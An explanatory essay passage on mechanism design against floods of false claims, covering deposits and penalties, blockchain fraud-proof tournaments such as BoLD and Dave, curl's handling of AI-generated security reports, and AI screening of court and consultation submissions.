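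Suppose the council takes a £100 deposit for each claim and refunds it if it accepts the claim. If it rejects 5 percent of true claims and accepts 10 percent of false ones, an honest person loses £5 per claim on average and a dishonest one loses £90. If Ana's company files 300 false claims, it can expect to lose £27,000. Splitting itself into 300 companies wouldn't help, since each would have to pay the deposit.

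The trouble is that Ben needs £100 before he can say anything. If he doesn't have it, it is no comfort that he would almost certainly get it back. The deposit also has to grow with what is at stake. If a false claim that succeeds is worth G, and succeeds with probability s, filing it is unprofitable only if the deposit D satisfies:

D > sG / (1 − s)

D has to be more than £222 when a successful false claim is worth £2,000, and more than £222,000 when it is worth £2 million, which few residents could pay.

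Random checks save the judge work but need harsher penalties. Suppose the council checks one in ten expense claims, always accurately, and pays the rest unread. Someone who can gain £2,000 from a false claim succeeds nine times out of ten, so the penalty has to be above £18,000 to make cheating unprofitable. If the council checked half the claims, a penalty above £2,000 would be enough. A penalty of £18,000 would ruin some people who had made an honest mistake, while a large company could treat it as a routine expense.

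### When a program is the judge

Blockchain engineers have worked out these trade-offs in unusual detail because a program decides their disputes and a lot of money depends on the outcome. Ethereum is a public ledger that many computers maintain. Calculations on it are expensive, so services such as Arbitrum do them elsewhere and post only the results to Ethereum. Anyone has about a week to dispute a result, and a program on Ethereum settles the dispute by the halving method. *Economic Censorship Games in Fraud Proofs* (2025) estimates that an attacker could steal about $10 billion from Arbitrum by getting a false result accepted.

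An honest party wins any such match if its messages arrive in time. An attacker's best hope is therefore to post so many false results, under so many names, that the honest party runs out of money or computing power. *Permissionless Refereed Tournaments* (Nehab and Teixeira, 2022) describes two older ways of handling several opponents. The honest party can face them all at once, which may overload its computers, or one after another, which may take far too long.

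A knockout tournament should be much faster. With 301 competitors, the winner plays only nine rounds, and doubling the number of competitors adds one more. But an attacker can ruin a simple tournament by entering the correct result and losing on purpose, which eliminates that result.

Nehab and Teixeira prevent this by making everybody commit to the whole calculation at the start. In the dispute over the council's accounts, Ana and Ben would each submit one code computed from their full list of running totals after each payment. It is practically impossible to find a different list with the same code, so nobody who has committed to the correct list can later give a false running total. Anybody else with the correct list can help defend it, even without trusting the person who submitted it.

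In a test of the method, one honest program competed against 300 dishonest ones on a calculation of about 10 billion instructions. The honest program won, and the tournament took 128 minutes.

Such a tournament would take far longer on Ethereum, because an attacker may be able to block the honest party's messages for up to a week. The referee can't distinguish a blocked player from one who is stalling, so it has to allow time for the delay. *BoLD* (Alvarez, Arneson and colleagues, 2024) calculates that eight false claims could make the tournament last five weeks. A version with three levels of detail, which takes less computing power, could last 27 weeks with only four false claims at each stage.

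BoLD, which Arbitrum has used since February 2025, runs the disputes at the same time, and they end within about two weeks however many false claims there are. But the honest side's costs rise in proportion to the attacker's. At each level of detail, an attacker's deposits can force the honest side to make as many deposits at the next level down, so Arbitrum makes each level's deposit several times larger than the one below. It recommends 3,600, 555 and 79 ether (Ethereum's currency). With these amounts, an attacker has to spend $6.46 for every $1 the honest side needs.

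Nehab, Coutinho de Paula and Teixeira (2024), in *Dave*, object that an attacker with about 6.5 times the honest side's money could therefore exhaust the honest side's funds and win. Their own protocol, also called Dave, is a tournament with short rounds. It eliminates a claim only after enough losses (21 in the recommended settings) to rule out blocked messages as the explanation. They compare what an honest defender would need against an attacker who spends 3 million ether. The last column divides the attacker's 3 million ether by the defender's deposit and expenses combined.

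| Protocol | Deposit (ether) | Expenses (ether) | Delay | Attacker's spending per ether the defender needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dave | 3 | 7 | 5 weeks | 300,000 |
| Permissionless Refereed Tournaments, one level | 1 | 1 | 22 weeks | 1.5 million |
| BoLD, one level | 1,000 | 3,000 | 1 week | 750 |
| BoLD, three levels | 3,600 | 461,539 | 1 week | 6.4 |

The defender gets this money back after winning, but needs it up front. Arbitrum valued a million ether at $2.56 billion, which makes the last row about $1.2 billion and the initial deposit alone about $9 million. Arbitrum says this doesn't exclude ordinary users, because they can pool their money through a program without trusting one another. Pooling helps only if enough of them notice the attack and contribute in time.

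Victor Shoup, a cryptographer who worked on BoLD, replied with a calculation that shows how large a deposit should be. Suppose the attacker has T to spend, each claim requires a deposit of B, and refuting a false claim costs P. The attacker can file T/B false claims, so the defender needs at most:

C = (T/B) × P + B

A small deposit allows many false claims, but a large one burdens the defender. C is smallest when B = √(TP), which gives C = 2√(TP). If Ana's company has £30,000 for false claims and each takes £3 of work to refute, the best deposit is £300. The company can then file 100 claims, and Ben needs £300 to refute them and £300 for his own deposit. A company with 100 times as much money would increase Ben's costs only tenfold, provided the council had set the deposit for that budget.

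Shoup, in *Fraud Proof Protocols*, accepts that the defender's costs grow even more slowly in Dave, with the logarithm of the attacker's budget. But he objects that a deposit of 3 ether makes delay too cheap. A single false claim can delay everybody by an extra 1.75 days, even if no messages are blocked. Arbitrum's users would lose about 200 ether in interest if they were all trying to withdraw their money at the time, but only about 1.4 ether in an ordinary week. Whether 3 ether is enough depends on whether the designers are planning for an ordinary week or a mass withdrawal.

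Each team has an interest in its own design, and the figures are calculations, not records of real attacks. But the teams agree on the main trade-off, which is that fighting false claims in rounds takes longer than fighting them all at once but uses fewer resources.

*BATTLE for Bitcoin* (2025) describes a way to reduce the money an honest party needs up front. Each round's winnings pay for the deposits in the next, so the number of disputes can roughly double each round. Someone who can afford one dispute could deal with 1,023 opponents in ten rounds. This protects people with little money, as long as they can pay for the first round and always win.

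The engineers' results depend on a referee that is always right about the last step. A council's chair makes mistakes, so a council couldn't copy these tournaments safely. If the chair rules for the honest side 95 percent of the time, the honest side has only a 63 percent chance of surviving nine rounds. With a million false claims there would be 20 rounds, and its chance would fall to 36 percent.

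### The reports sent to curl

Until the end of January 2026, curl paid people who found security flaws in it. Such a reward is nearly the reverse of a deposit, because the sender gains if the report is right and loses nothing if it is wrong. If the reward were $1,000 and a report that takes a minute to generate had a 5 percent chance of being right, sending it would be worth $50 on average.

Fewer than one report in 20 was valid by the time the project ended the payments, according to the summary of Stenberg's talk in *Don’t Insert Crazy! On cURL and AI Slop*. Some reports described functions that didn't exist and crashes that had never happened. Stenberg had asked people to declare whether they had used AI, but they stopped admitting it after three or four reports. In a notice quoted in TechRadar's *Curl will stop bug bounties program due to avalanche of AI slop*, the project concluded that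 rewards gave people too strong an incentive to make up problems.

The junk reports then largely disappeared. Stenberg (2026) writes in *High-Quality Chaos* that about 15 to 16 percent of reports were now real vulnerabilities. He thinks the main cause was better AI tools rather than the end of the payments. In Elektroniktidningen's *New problem*, he points out that many other projects saw the same change.

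The security reports curl receives have improved, but handling them has not become less work. According to Elektroniktidningen's *Nödrop*, curl received a report every 50 hours on average in 2025 and one a day by spring 2026. If 5 percent were valid before and 15.5 percent are valid now, the number that aren't vulnerabilities has risen from about three a week to about six. Some of those are still useful, since around 30 percent of all reports describe ordinary bugs. But according to Stenberg's slides, *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026), each report takes hours to days to assess, and better reports take longer.

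In July, curl stopped accepting security reports for about five weeks so that its team could rest, as Pinggy's *curl's Summer of Bliss* (2026) describes. The pause treated everybody equally, but anyone who found a serious flaw during it had no way to report it to the team privately. In one especially bad week in October, the project received about ten reports a day, roughly 21 times the 2025 rate.

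Many people have advised Stenberg to ignore anything made with AI. In *ignore the slop* (2026), Stenberg answers that the reports are typically accurate, so ignoring them would leave curl's users exposed to real flaws. The listening formula leads to the same conclusion, because a 15 percent chance of finding a vulnerability in a program with billions of installations is worth several hours of reading a report, whether a person or an AI wrote it.

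Curl instead chose to share the work more widely. Stenberg (2026), in *Daniel's week, October 24*, announced that the project would handle flaws of low and medium severity in public, so that people outside its small security team could help. Attackers can then read about a flaw before users have a corrected version, but this risk is smaller than it used to be, because anyone with the same AI tools can find many of the same flaws. The project also limited each contributor to two open proposals for changing the code, whether or not they use AI.

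The form of a report also affects how much work it takes to handle. On November 5, a scanning service that curl had asked to join, run by the AI company Anthropic, sent curl 45 claimed vulnerabilities in one email. Stenberg (2026) says in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that each came with a reproducer, a small program or set of instructions that triggers the flaw. Like Ana's list of seven invoices, a reproducer is a short proof that anybody can check. It shows that the bug exists, but somebody still has to decide whether an attacker could use it, and Stenberg says in his slides that AI remains weak at this. Requiring reproducers would also turn away people who notice a real problem but can't write a reproducer for it.

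### Screening by software

Courts and public consultations have the same problem, but there is less evidence about its size. In the Schneier on Security essay *AI-Generated Text and the Detection Arms Race*, the security expert Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders report that AI-generated filings are flooding courts, particularly from people without lawyers, and that AI-generated comments are flooding lawmakers, but they give no figures for either. Some of the filings may be frivolous and others may come from people with good cases who could never afford a lawyer, and a fee or a page limit would burden both groups.

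People can flood a consultation without AI. In 2017, the US Federal Communications Commission received more than 22 million comments on its plan to repeal net neutrality, and New York's Attorney General later found that nearly 18 million were fake. An official who groups identical comments and answers each argument once can handle a million copies almost as easily as one. Language models make grouping harder because they can word every copy differently.

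Schneier and Sanders describe courts, employers and journals that now use AI to sort what AI has written. Suppose curl had a program that removed 90 percent of the reports that aren't vulnerabilities and 5 percent of those that are. At ten reports a day, 15 percent of them real, the team would have two or three left to read each day, but it would miss a real vulnerability about every two weeks.

This works only until senders adapt. Someone who can run the same program can keep rewriting a false report until a version passes. If each version has an independent 10 percent chance of passing, ten attempts will get the report through 65 percent of the time. Keeping the program secret or charging for each attempt would make this harder. Schneier and Sanders expect that defensive AI will never fully win the contest.

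Software can also check papers before authors submit them. For the 2026 conference, STOC's *Experimental Program* offered authors a tool based on Google's Gemini model that looked for mathematical mistakes in their drafts. Honest authors who use such a tool save the committee work by correcting mistakes before they submit. But the committee still has to choose among the correct papers, and there may be many more of them.
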